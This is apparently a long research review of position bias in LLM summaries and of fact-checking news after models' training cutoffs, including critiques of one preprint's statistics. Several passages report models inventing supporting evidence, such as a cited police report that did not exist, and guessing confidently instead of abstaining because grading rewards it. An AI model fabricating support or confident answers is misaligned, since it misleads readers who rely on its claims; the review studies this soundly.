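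One peer reviewer noted that the similarity ranges for the three parts overlap heavily across models and asked whether the effect was real. Alessa and colleagues responded with paired t-tests, subtracting the middle part's similarity from the first part's for each summary. The test statistic, t, is the average difference divided by its standard error, which is how much that average typically varies by chance. A t above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The t values ranged from 18.3 to 28.3 for the five models listed, which don't include GPT-3.5-turbo.

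The bias towards the opening is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. But with about 1,000 summaries per test, even a very small bias would be statistically significant, so the t-tests don't show that the bias is large enough to matter to a reader.

The result for Phi-3-mini on interviews can't be right as published. The average gap is about 0.001, yet 4.9% of the summaries have a gap above 0.05. With that much variation around so small an average, t could be at most 6, but the t listed in the replies is 19.9. The averages and the test may come from different runs.

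### How much depends on the threshold

The same reviewer objected that Alessa and colleagues had not justified the 0.05 threshold or tried other values. The team replied that the threshold was "a simple heuristic" and listed it as a limitation.

The published figures are enough for a rough check. The average gap and the t-value together show how widely the gaps vary. For reviews, the standard deviation is about 0.020 for Llama-3-8B and 0.032 for Gemma-3-27B. If the gaps follow a bell curve, other thresholds would have given approximately these primacy scores:

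| Threshold | Llama-3-8B, reviews | Gemma-3-27B, reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 81% |
| 0.03 | 27% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 6% | 25% |
| 0.07 | 0.5% | 9% |

The estimates at 0.05 are close to the measured 7.0% and 23.7%, so assuming a bell curve seems reasonable for these two models. A slightly lower threshold would have roughly quadrupled Llama's score, and a slightly higher one would have reduced it almost to zero. A figure such as "5.94% of summaries show primacy bias" therefore depends as much on the choice of 0.05 as on the models.

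Based on the first row of the table, both models' summaries seem to be closer to the first third than to the middle about equally often. Gemma still scores more than three times as high because its gaps are larger.

Larger gaps do not necessarily mean that newer models favor openings more strongly. In other runs with different instructions, Llama-3-8B scored about 22% on the same kind of review, and its summaries were much more similar to their sources (0.909 for the first third, against 0.855). The length or style of a summary can apparently triple the score without a change of model. Qwen's and Gemma's summaries are also very similar to their sources, so part of their larger gaps may have the same cause.

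### The missing final third

Two reviewers pointed out that the score doesn't use the last third of the source. If the review in the invented example kept its complaints for the end, its middle and last thirds would trade places. The summary would then have a similarity of 0.97 to the first third, 0.96 to the middle and 0.86 to the end. It would cover the ending as poorly as it covered the middle before, but it would no longer count as biased, because the score depends on the gap between the first and middle thirds, which would be only 0.01.

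Alessa and colleagues replied that they had left the ending out on purpose, to keep primacy bias separate from recency bias, an excess reliance on the end of a text. They added that others could adapt the score to measure recency. The area chair agreed but noted that the team hadn't done this, and asked them either to measure recency or to explain why the paper should cover only primacy.

The averages provide some of the missing information. The last third has the lowest similarity in eleven of the twelve rows. In the other, Phi-3-mini on reviews, it is 0.001 above the middle third. The summaries show no general preference for endings on these texts. Because of its design, the score probably misses some summaries that cover the first two thirds well but neglect the last.

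### Whether openings deserve more weight

A summary may draw heavily on the opening of a source because more of the important information is there. A high primacy score is therefore a sign of bias only if the summary uses the opening more than the importance of its content justifies.

Alessa and colleagues defended even coverage of interviews partly as a way to avoid taking statements "out of context", but the area chair's objection is hard to answer. A broadcast interview usually begins with the host introducing the guest and the subject, and a summary without these would be useless. The argument for even coverage is only slightly better for reviews, since many begin by naming the product and giving a verdict. The decisive passage can come late in some other documents, such as legal texts.

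*Not Lost After All* (Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2025) used a different standard, comparing the summaries of five models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and Phi-3, with human ones. The source texts were news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, BBC articles (the XSum dataset) and written chat dialogues (SAMSum).

To trace each summary sentence to its sources, they used a cross-encoder, a model that takes a summary sentence and a source sentence together and scores how closely their meanings match. They tested it on 2,000 pairs of articles and summaries in which professional annotators had marked the contributing sentences. On both news collections, 78% of the sentences the cross-encoder picked were correct. For an older method based on shared pairs of words, the figure was 50% on XSum and 59% on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles.

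They then recorded where the contributing sentences appeared in the source, on a scale from 0 (the beginning) to 1 (the end). Coverage spread evenly across the source would give an average of 0.5.

| Source texts | Human summaries | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* | 0.32 | 0.36 to 0.42 |
| XSum | 0.31 | 0.35 to 0.40 |
| SAMSum | 0.40 | 0.43 to 0.45 |

The models relied on openings less than people did. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that apparent position biases mostly reflect sensible choices about content. Their figures are still compatible with those from San Diego, because every average for the models is below 0.5, which means the models also drew more on the first half than on the second. The models therefore show primacy bias relative to even coverage, though slightly too little of it relative to human practice.

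But human summaries aren't a neutral standard for every purpose. News articles put the main facts first by convention, and the human summary in XSum is a single introductory sentence, which leaves little room for later details. On scientific papers, where the convention is weaker, one model, Mistral-7B, took 38% of its summary content from the first section, compared with 27% for the human summaries. On government reports, the distribution of where GPT-3.5-turbo drew its content was statistically indistinguishable from the human one.

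As with tone, the San Diego study has no human baseline for primacy bias, so its scores show that the summaries use the source unevenly but not how much of that unevenness is a mistake.

### The shuffling test

Shuffling the source's sentences before summarizing can separate the effect of position from that of content. If the summary still resembles the sentences that originally came first, their content must be the reason.

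In one of their attempted remedies, Alessa and colleagues used a program to split each text at its full stops and shuffle the pieces. The prompt told the model that the text was out of order and asked for a full summary. For Llama-3-8B on reviews, the primacy score was 11.5%, compared with 7.0% in the basic run. They present the test in their preprint as confirmation that the model relies on word order. However, if the model had simply been favouring the start of its prompt, one might have expected the score to fall.

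Part of the puzzle is that 7.0% seems to be the wrong figure for comparison:

| Llama-3-8B on reviews | Primacy score | First third | Middle third | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic run, sentences in order | 7.0% | 0.855 | 0.837 | 0.018 |
| Five runs with other instructions, sentences in order | 21.8% to 22.9% | 0.909 | 0.881 | 0.028 |
| Sentences shuffled | 11.5% | 0.899 | 0.888 | 0.011 |

The five instructions differ considerably, but their results are nearly identical and far from those of the basic run, most likely because these runs shared a setting that the basic run lacked, perhaps one that allowed longer summaries. The shuffled run has similarities close to theirs, so it probably had that setting too. Compared with these runs, shuffling cut the primacy score by about half and the average gap by about 60%, from 0.028 to 0.011. The figure for interviews fell from about 19% or 20%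 to 8.0%.

The meaning of this fall depends on whether the team cut the shuffled or the unshuffled text into thirds. The preprint defines the score using thirds of "the original context" but doesn't repeat or change the definition for the shuffled run.

- Suppose the thirds came from the text in its original order. Shuffling scatters the opening sentences through the prompt, so the model can't favour them for their position. The remaining gap of 0.011 would then come from their content, and the 0.017 that disappeared would come from position.
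- Suppose instead that the thirds came from the shuffled text. Each third is then a random mixture of sentences, and on average none has better content than another. The remaining 0.011 would come from position, and the lost 0.017 from the content of the original opening.

The two cases lead to opposite conclusions about whether position or content matters more. The definition's wording slightly favours the first case, but "original" may only distinguish the source from the summary. The run therefore can't serve as a control until the team states which text it used.

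As well as changing the position of the text, shuffling breaks up arguments and leaves pronouns with nothing to refer to. The share of summaries with a changed tone rose from 14.5% in the basic run to 21.2% in the shuffled run, which suggests that the model handled the jumbled reviews less well.

### Changing the order of whole documents

Moving whole documents avoids this problem because each text stays readable. The content is the same in every order, so any difference between orders must be due to position.

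Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, collected 120 American news articles on abortion and arranged them in 40 sets of three. Each set had one article in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against, all of similar length. Ma instructed Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a neutral overview of each set that represented all sides fairly. The model summarised each set six times, once for each possible order of the articles, which produced 240 summaries of about 150 to 220 words.

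Ma compared each summary with each article in three ways. BERTScore measures similarity of meaning, ROUGE-L measures shared wording, and SummaC estimates whether the article supports the summary's statements. Only BERTScore showed a reliable effect:

| Article's stance | BERTScore gain, first place over second | BERTScore gain, first place over third |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Neutral | 0.027 | 0.028 |
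| Against | 0.024 | 0.021 |

The second and third positions did not differ reliably from each other, so the advantage is limited to the first article rather than declining gradually through the prompt. Position explained about 7% of the variation in BERTScore for the favourable and neutral articles and about 4% for the opposing ones.

Ma interprets this as the model adopting the first article's vocabulary and line of argument. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, and one might expect borrowed vocabulary to raise ROUGE-L as well. Of the three stances, only articles in favour came close to showing an effect on ROUGE-L. The experiment also covers only one model and one topic, so it shows that article order can bias a summary, but not how often or how strongly it does so in general.

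Rahimi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with pairs of documents and mostly found the opposite preference. For each of their three collections, they joined 500 pairs and had the five models summarise them in both orders. They counted how many sentences from one document in each pair contributed to the summary in each order. In 11 of the 15 combinations of model and collection, summaries drew reliably more on that document when it came second, and in two they drew reliably more on it when it came first. Both exceptions involved a small Llama model.

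They describe the effects as modest, which fits most of the results but not all. On the chat dialogues, the Llama model used 3.41 sentences from a document when it came first and 2.58 when it came second, a drop of about a quarter. On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, Mistral-7B used more sentences from a document when it came second, 5.42 compared with 4.58. In 27 of 30 comparisons, the models drew on the same relative positions within each document whichever came first.

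*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested models from the Gemma and Llama families on sets of news articles, varying whether a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article came first. Order made little difference to how much the summaries' wording overlapped with that of reference summaries, with scores typically changing by less than 0.02. This is weaker evidence about whether one article gained influence at another's expense, and Ma's word-overlap measure missed the effect that BERTScore detected.

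These experiments show that position alone can change a summary, but the direction of the effect varies with the model and the texts, so they don't support a general rule that models prefer what comes first.

### Order effects in the tools that grade summaries

The AI models that researchers use to judge summaries can have position biases too. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) asked each of four model judges to choose the better summary in 1,200 pairs, then asked again with the summaries in the opposite order. When the judges could not declare a tie, GPT-OSS-120b picked the same position both times in 24% of the pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%, which means their choices in those pairs depended on the order rather than the summaries.

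Positional bias also affects programs that check long summaries for factual support. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) reordered the source documents by their similarity to the summary. This changed the scores, although the order of the documents shouldn't affect whether they support the summary.

The San Diego study avoids the first of these problems because its sentiment judge labelled one text at a time and its primacy score uses no judge.

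### Why transformers favour some positions

Most language models are transformers, networks with many layers. A transformer represents each token of a text as a vector, and each layer updates that vector with a weighted average of other tokens' vectors. These weights are called attention. In causal attention, each token's average covers only that token and those before it. Models need this restriction because they learn by predicting the next word, which would be trivial if later words were available.

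The restriction gives early tokens an advantage that grows from layer to layer. For example, if every token in a four-token text spreads its attention equally over itself and all earlier tokens, the last token's vector contains a quarter of each token after one layer. In the second layer, the last token averages all four vectors, which all contain some of the first token, so the first token's share rises to 52%.

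Real layers add the average to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it, an arrangement called a residual connection. This preserves more of the most recent token. If each layer keeps half of the old vector, the first and last tokens both end up with more weight than those between them:

| Share of each token in the last token's vector | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
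| One layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers, each keeping half of the old vector | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

An explanation that assumes equal attention is only a sketch, because trained models don't spread their attention equally. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) develops the general theory and shows that causal attention and residual connections can together produce a U-shaped pattern of influence in networks with a finite number of layers.

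The U shape became widely known in 2023, when Nelson Liu and colleagues published *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question and several documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position in the prompt. Accuracy was highest when it came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. They found the same pattern when models had to look up an entry in a long list. Both tasks required finding one fact in inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, and the models tested are now several generations old.

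Attention sinks, which researchers described in 2023, are another proposed cause. Trained transformers often put a great deal of attention on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens mean. The usual explanation is that attention weights must add up to 1, so when a token has nothing relevant to attend to, the surplus goes to these first tokens. Sinks are limited evidence for primacy bias, because the first token is often just a marker for the start of the text, and a high attention weight doesn't prove that a token's content affected the output.

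Training data probably also contribute. News writing puts the main points first, and a model trained on many articles and their summaries can learn to summarise from the top. This could help explain why preferences differ between models with similar architectures.

### Measurements layer by layer

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), a team in Tehran, measured how much each position contributes to a model's predictions, without relying on attention weights, in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*. They studied GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. The San Diego study also included Llama-3-8B.

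They slid a ten-word window along eight texts, one word at a time, so that each word occupied every position in turn and content did not differ between positions. For every window, they used layer conductance to calculate how much each word contributed, through each layer, to the prediction of the next word. Layer conductance tracks how the prediction changes as the input goes from blank to the real text.

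The results were almost the same for all texts, including one with its words scrambled (correlations above 0.99), so the pattern comes from the models rather than the texts. In early layers, the last two of the ten positions accounted for roughly 30% to 40% of the importance, compared with 20% if all positions counted equally. Their share rose steadily through the layers, and the final layer depended almost entirely on the last word.

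The effect of the opening was much weaker. In Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo, the first two positions had just over 25% of the importance in the early layers and less in later ones. In Phi-2, their share was low throughout. Nouns, verbs and other content words gained more from an early position than words such as "the" and "of".

These findings make it hard to attribute primacy in summaries to architecture alone, because Llama-3-8B relied mainly on recent words in this simple setting. But a strong recency effect is to be expected, since the next word usually depends heavily on the one just before it. The setting is also very different from summarizing a 2,000-token review. When the team lengthened the window to 50 words, the middle positions became less important, which is closer to the U shape.

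### Input length and the fading of primacy

Studies of long inputs have often failed to find the U shape. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) argue that this is because the shape depends on the share of the model's context window that the input fills. The context window is the largest amount of text a model can process at once.

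They tested six open models with context windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each test contained a short passage with a few facts, such as who is younger than whom, and a question about it. They placed the passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text and varied the total length from 6% to 100% of the context window. They defined primacy bias as accuracy with the passage at the beginning minus accuracy with it in the middle, and recency bias as accuracy with it at the end minus accuracy with it in the middle.

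When the input filled up to about half the context window, the models did worst with the passage in the middle. In longer inputs, accuracy for passages at the beginning fell steeply, to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy for those at the end held up. With a full window, Llama-3-70B did best when the passage came last and worst when it came first.

Some questions only required finding a stated fact, while others required drawing a conclusion from it. When a model could find the fact, the fact's position made much less difference to whether the model reached the right conclusion. Veseli and colleagues infer that position mainly affects whether a model finds the information, and has only a small effect on how well it then reasons.

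The San Diego results loosely fit this account. An average-length review of 2,180 tokens filled about 53% of Phi-3-mini's window, 27% of Llama-3-8B's and 13% of GPT-3.5-turbo's. The primacy scores on reviews rose in the same order, from 5.4% to 7.0% and 7.6%. But the scores are close together and the three models differ in many other ways, so these results can't establish the cause.

The experiment also tested question answering, where one passage is relevant and the rest is padding, whereas most of the text may be relevant in a summary. Even among question-answering tests, the results vary. *lost-In-The-Later* posed open-ended questions in English, Spanish and Danish. It found that models tended to overlook information later in the text they were given, with no sign of the advantage for endings.

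If the half-window rule also applies to summaries, larger context windows won't remove primacy bias from everyday use. A 3,000-token article fills just over 2% of a 128,000-token window, far below the level at which Veseli and colleagues saw the bias fade.

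## Fact-checking news from after the training cutoff

### A true item and its negation

A model without a search tool can check news only against what it learned in training. Alessa and colleagues tested this kind of fact-checking by giving Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini pairs of statements, with each pair containing a real news item and its negation. An invented example is "Parliament passed the bill on Tuesday" and "Parliament did not pass the bill on Tuesday".

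The only answers allowed were "True" and "False", so a model that had no information about the event had to guess.

The main measure is strict accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model judges both statements correctly:

strict accuracy = (pairs with "True" for the real item and "False" for its negation) / (all pairs)

A model that answers "True" to everything judges every real item correctly but has a strict accuracy of zero. Independent coin flips would score 25%, because two flips must both be right. If a model ignores the content and answers "True" at random with probability p, its expected strict accuracy is p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

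To see what the cutoff changes, the team subtracted strict accuracy on later news from strict accuracy on earlier news and dropped the sign. A model that improved after its cutoff would therefore have the same gap as one that got worse by the same amount. In practice, all three got worse:

| Model and period | "True" to real items | "True" to negated items | Difference | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
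| Llama-3-8B, before cutoff | 74% | 54% | 20 points | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B, after cutoff | 75% | 58% | 17 points | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before cutoff | 48% | 42% | 6 points | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after cutoff | 35% | 28% | 7 points | 15% |
| Phi-3-mini, before cutoff | 14% | 3% | 11 points | 12% |
| Phi-3-mini, after cutoff | 9% | 2% | 7 points | 8% |

The gap is 5 points for Llama-3-8B and 4 for each of the others. (The preprint's text gives 6 for Llama-3.2-3B, because it uses a strict accuracy of 13% where the table of results has 15%.) Only one of the six strict accuracies is above the coin-flip level, by one point, and it is for old news. These models were poor at this task even on events from the period their training data covered.

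### What the 60.33% measures

The headline figure uses only the real items from after the cutoff. The three models accepted 75%, 35% and 9% of them, so they wrongly rejected 25%, 65% and 91%, a mean of 60.33%. The preprint's figure of 57.33% doesn't match its own table, where the acceptance rates add up to 119. They would have to add up to 128 to give 57.33%.

The same calculation for news from before the cutoff gives 54.67% (the mean of 26%, 52% and 86%), which is about nine-tenths of the headline rate, although the models could have learned about these events in training. Llama-3-8B even rejected slightly fewer real items after its cutoff than before.

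A program that always printed "True" would have an error rate of 0% on this measure, and one that always printed "False" would have 100%, though neither would contain any information about the news. Phi-3-mini comes close to always answering "False", which it did for 91% of the real items from after its cutoff and 98% of the negated ones.

The difference column in the table is a better guide, because it compares how often a model answers "True" to real items and to negated ones. A model that ignored the content would have a difference of zero. Across the cutoff, the difference goes from 20 points to 17 for Llama-3-8B, from 6 to 7 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 11 to 7 for Phi-3-mini. These changes are small compared with the large gaps between the models' rejection rates.

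The published rates also determine how each model answered the two halves of a pair:

| Model, after cutoff | Both right | "True" to both | "False" to both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 21% | 54% | 21% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15% | 20% | 57% | 8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 8% | 1% | 90% | 1% |

In at least three-quarters of the pairs, the model gave the same answer to a statement and its negation. The two statements share nearly all their words, so a model that responds mainly to the topic will tend to treat them alike. These matching answers are also why strict accuracy can fall below 25% even when the models are no worse than chance at telling true from false.

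When a model gave different answers to a sentence and its negation, it was right more often than wrong, even about events it couldn't have learned about. Some of these events may have been predictable. The negated sentences may also have sounded odd, since news items rarely report that something did not happen.

The 60.33% therefore largely measures how readily three small models answer "False". It doesn't measure how often a model invents an event, or how often it would give a verdict if it could abstain. It also isn't a good measure of the cutoff's effect, because the rate was nearly as high for old news.

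### Problems with the news sample

One peer reviewer asked how the team had separated predictable events, such as a president serving out a known term, from unpredictable ones, such as disasters and resignations. A model can judge predictable events correctly without any news from the period. Alessa and colleagues acknowledged this limitation but argued that comparing answers to true and negated items still gives "a consistent measure of hallucination".

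Pairing the statements answers only part of the objection. It exposes a model that gives the same answer to everything, but a model can still judge both statements correctly without knowing what happened if the event was predictable. The headline figure also excludes the negated items, so it doesn't even rule out a model that always gives the same answer.

The reviewer also asked whether every item fell after every model's cutoff. The team gave cutoffs of March 2023 for Llama-3-8B, October 2023 for Phi-3-mini and October 2024 for Llama-3.2-3B, and said it had collected all the items after April 2025, which is at least six months after the latest cutoff.

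A more serious problem is that the old and new items come from different sources. The new items are political news from nine outlets, whereas the old ones are a random sample of articles from 27 American publications. With about 2,700 pairs in each period, chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 4 or 5 points in strict accuracy, but a change of subject or writing style could. Using the same outlets and subjects before and after the cutoff would rule out that explanation. The team said it would try to add subjects other than politics, and each item has a date so that other researchers can select a period.

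### Larger models lose more at the cutoff

Tests of larger models show a much clearer effect. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) assembled about 6,000 claims, many from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. It allowed models to answer "Unknown" and compared claims from before 2024 with claims from 2025.

Their main score is macro F1. For each class of claim, true or false, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's verdicts for that class that are right) and recall (the share of claims in that class that it identifies):

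F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Yang and colleagues also report a correlation between verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for random guessing.

| Model | Macro F1, before and after | Correlation, before and after | "Unknown", before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.07%, 48.74% | 0.405, −0.022 | 7.53%, 29.00% |
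| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.92%, 45.40% | 0.360, −0.066 | 8.30%, 29.75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.39%, 48.54% | 0.332, 0.003 | 10.81%, 29.25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.91%, 64.36% | 0.471, 0.291 | 5.59%, 9.00% |

GPT-4o's verdicts were moderately informative on the old news but no better than guesses on the new, yet it still gave a definite verdict on 71% of the new claims. The small models in the San Diego study could barely tell true from false even in the old news, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

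Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance fell much less than the other models' did. Yang and colleagues credit its strong results partly to its recent release, which gave it access to newer information. They used the same dates for every model, so the new claims were further past some models' cutoffs than others.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *CANDY* by splitting their claims at each model's own cutoff. They collected 20,435 Chinese claims from 2017 to 2024, about half of them false, and tested 19 models. Average accuracy was 77.3% on claims from before the cutoff and 70.4% on later ones. GPT-4o, the best model, fell from 86.2% to 76.2%. Several small open models labelled most claims false, as Phi-3-mini did in the San Diego test.

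Guo and colleagues also asked models to explain their answers, not just give one-word verdicts. One model confirmed a claim that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people in a land dispute and cited a police report, but the police had found that no such case existed. Annotators found flaws in 4,891 of 22,000 explanations from eleven models. The most common flaw was invented support of this kind, especially in two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-QwQ-Plus. On claims from after their cutoffs, invented support accounted for more than 40% of each model's flawed explanations.

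A reader might be less likely to trust such an answer if it included a note that the model's information stopped at a certain date. On average, the models included this note less than 30% of the time, and only Yi-large did so consistently. But Guo and colleagues report this rate for claims from before the cutoffs, where the note is less relevant, so the rate for later claims may be higher.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

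These comparisons assume that a model's knowledge stops at a known date. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week, such as who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. A language model wrote about 8,400 questions from news stories, and the team discarded four-fifths of them by hand, including those about scheduled events and results already reported. The San Diego items were not filtered for predictability in this way.

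The prompt told each model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct answer, and its scores agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 500 questions. A statistical method then searched for dates when a model's average score changed abruptly.

| Model | Cutoff given by developer | Cutoff given by the model | Detected changes | Questions declined after the last change |
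|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma-3-27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |

Asking a model for its training cutoff is unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B gave a date almost three years before the one its developer stated, and two years before its scores dropped.

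Several models' scores also dropped more than once. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the developer may have trained it on data up to early 2023 and then added a smaller amount of later material. Such a model may have learned very little about some events before its official cutoff. This doesn't affect the San Diego results, because all the new items there came well after the official cutoffs.

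After their last drop, models declined between 13% of questions (Gemma-3-4B) and 99% (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Pęzik and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less likely to decline. This is true of the two Gemma models, but in the same table Ministral-8B declined 92% of questions and Llama-3.1-8B declined 81%, both far more than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

### How the question affects abstention

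In LLMLagBench, GPT-4o declined to answer almost every question about events after its cutoff, but in RealFactBench it answered "Unknown" to only 29% of the new claims. Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar contrast, declining 86% of the questions and answering "Unknown" to 30% of the claims. This is partly because the prompts in LLMLagBench told models not to speculate, while those in RealFactBench told them to act as a fact-checking expert and give detailed reasoning.

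The form of the question probably matters too. A model has to supply a name to answer "Who won the election?", but it only has to accept or reject a claim that a certain candidate won. In addition, many of the claims in RealFactBench are rumours, which a model may reject because they sound false.

Guo and colleagues took claims that models had often misjudged and rephrased them as questions. GPT-4o's rate of invented support fell to 14%, and it reasoned better or admitted that it lacked the information. If this applies more widely, a model is more likely to invent support for a plain statement than for the same claim phrased as a question. The San Diego test used plain statements and also removed the option to abstain.

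### Verdicts before the evidence arrives

In real fact-checking, evidence about a new event builds up over several days. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) imitated this with 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025. A language model wrote the claims, and people checked them. About a third were true, a third false and a third ambiguous.

Models judged each claim with evidence available three days before the event, on the day itself and three days afterwards. Xu and colleagues scored the verdicts against the claim's final status and, separately, against the label that the available evidence would justify. Under the second standard, a claim that later proved true counts as "Ambiguous" if nothing had yet confirmed it. Three days before the event, 3,698 of the claims were ambiguous by this standard.

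| Model | Three days before, by final status | Three days before, by available evidence | Three days after, by final status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% | 80.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.9% | 68.4% | 81.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.7% | 78.7% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.6% | 37.8% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.9% | 23.7% | 69.8% |

The middle column shows whether a model withholds a verdict when the evidence is insufficient. GPT-5.2 usually did. Llama-3.3-70B mostly gave definite verdicts on events that had not yet happened, as did Qwen3-4B, one of the models the San Diego team added to its summary tests.

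A fixed answer can again get high accuracy. A program that always printed "Ambiguous" would score 84% in the middle column, but its macro F1 over the three labels would be only about 30%. GPT-5.2 had a macro F1 of 64%, the highest of the 18 models, so it was not just giving the most common label.

Llama-3.1-8B's results are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues count it among the models most aware of uncertainty because its accuracy rose by 38 points from the first standard to the second. But it judged only half the claims correctly even when the evidence was available, so some of its apparent caution may be a tendency to answer "Ambiguous" regardless of the evidence.

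### Why training and grading reward guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to both main stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would imitate the text very poorly. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to produce plausible statements, including statements about facts it has no way to work out.

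They make this precise by comparing two tasks: writing valid statements, and sorting given statements into valid and invalid ones. The error rates on the two tasks are related by

writing error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V| / |E| − m

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible but false ones, and m measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Pretraining tends to keep m small.

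If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, a model has no basis for telling the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so its sorting error is near one-half. With only one right date, |V| / |E| is close to zero, so the writing error must be near 100% if the model gives a date. The same applies to the details of an unpredictable event after the cutoff. True-or-false questions need a separate version of the result, because they have only one wrong answer and a guess is right half the time.

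The second stage, post-training, could teach a model to abstain, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know". Suppose two models know the answers to 60 of 100 true-or-false questions. One abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses and, on average, scores 80 and makes 20 errors. Developers who select models by such scores will favour the model that guesses, although it knows no more than the other.

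In LLMLagBench, Mistral-small-3.2-24b declined nearly all questions about events in 2025 and got all 15 of its attempted answers wrong. A version of it with further training got full marks on 20 of 252 questions from after its cutoff and no marks on 81%. Ordinary accuracy would rank the second model higher, even though its full marks came from lucky guesses or errors by the judge.

Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the others. Suppose a wrong answer costs c points and a model has probability p of being right. A guess then earns p − (1 − p)c on average, which is above zero only if

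p > c / (1 + c)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should guess if it has any chance of being right. With a one-point penalty, it should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and with a three-point penalty, only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Human preferences may also encourage models to invent answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during post-training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so a model can earn a higher reward for a plausible invention than for admitting ignorance.

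Researchers disagree about how much it could help to improve incentives. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. By that standard, a model that abstained would also fail, but it would not mislead anyone. The same review cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right, which is the ability that abstention requires.

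The incentive to guess can't explain the San Diego figures, because the instruction didn't let the models abstain. LLMLagBench is a better test of the theory, since it gave every model the same chance to decline. Some models declined often, which suggests that developers can already train models to abstain when the prompt gives them the option, even though most tests give no credit for it.

### Abstention by current models

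*AA-Omniscience* (2025) uses the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. The test consists of difficult factual questions from many fields, and a model's index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Abstaining doesn't lower the index. When the company Artificial Analysis (2025) released the test in November 2025, even the best models scored just above 0, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

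Scores rose quickly in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had an index of 43 in results from Artificial Analysis and got 67% of answers right, which means that 24% were wrong. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, leads the newer results with an index of 67 and 79% of answers right, so 12% were wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

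The number of errors halved, mainly because the newer model can answer more questions correctly. The last column, which consists mainly of abstentions, did not change. When the newer model didn't get a question right, it still gave a wrong answer more than half the time (12 of 21) instead of abstaining, though this was an improvement on Fable 5.1 (24 of 33).

The test also reports this last share separately, as a hallucination rate. In the earlier results, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model with little knowledge can reach such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so the rate is a poor guide to usefulness without the share of right answers. In the newer results, Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting has the lowest rate.

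AA-Omniscience covers established knowledge, so its rates may not apply to news. A model can't recall an event from after its cutoff, so without a search tool it can avoid errors only by abstaining.

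## Errors in news answers from assistants that can search the web

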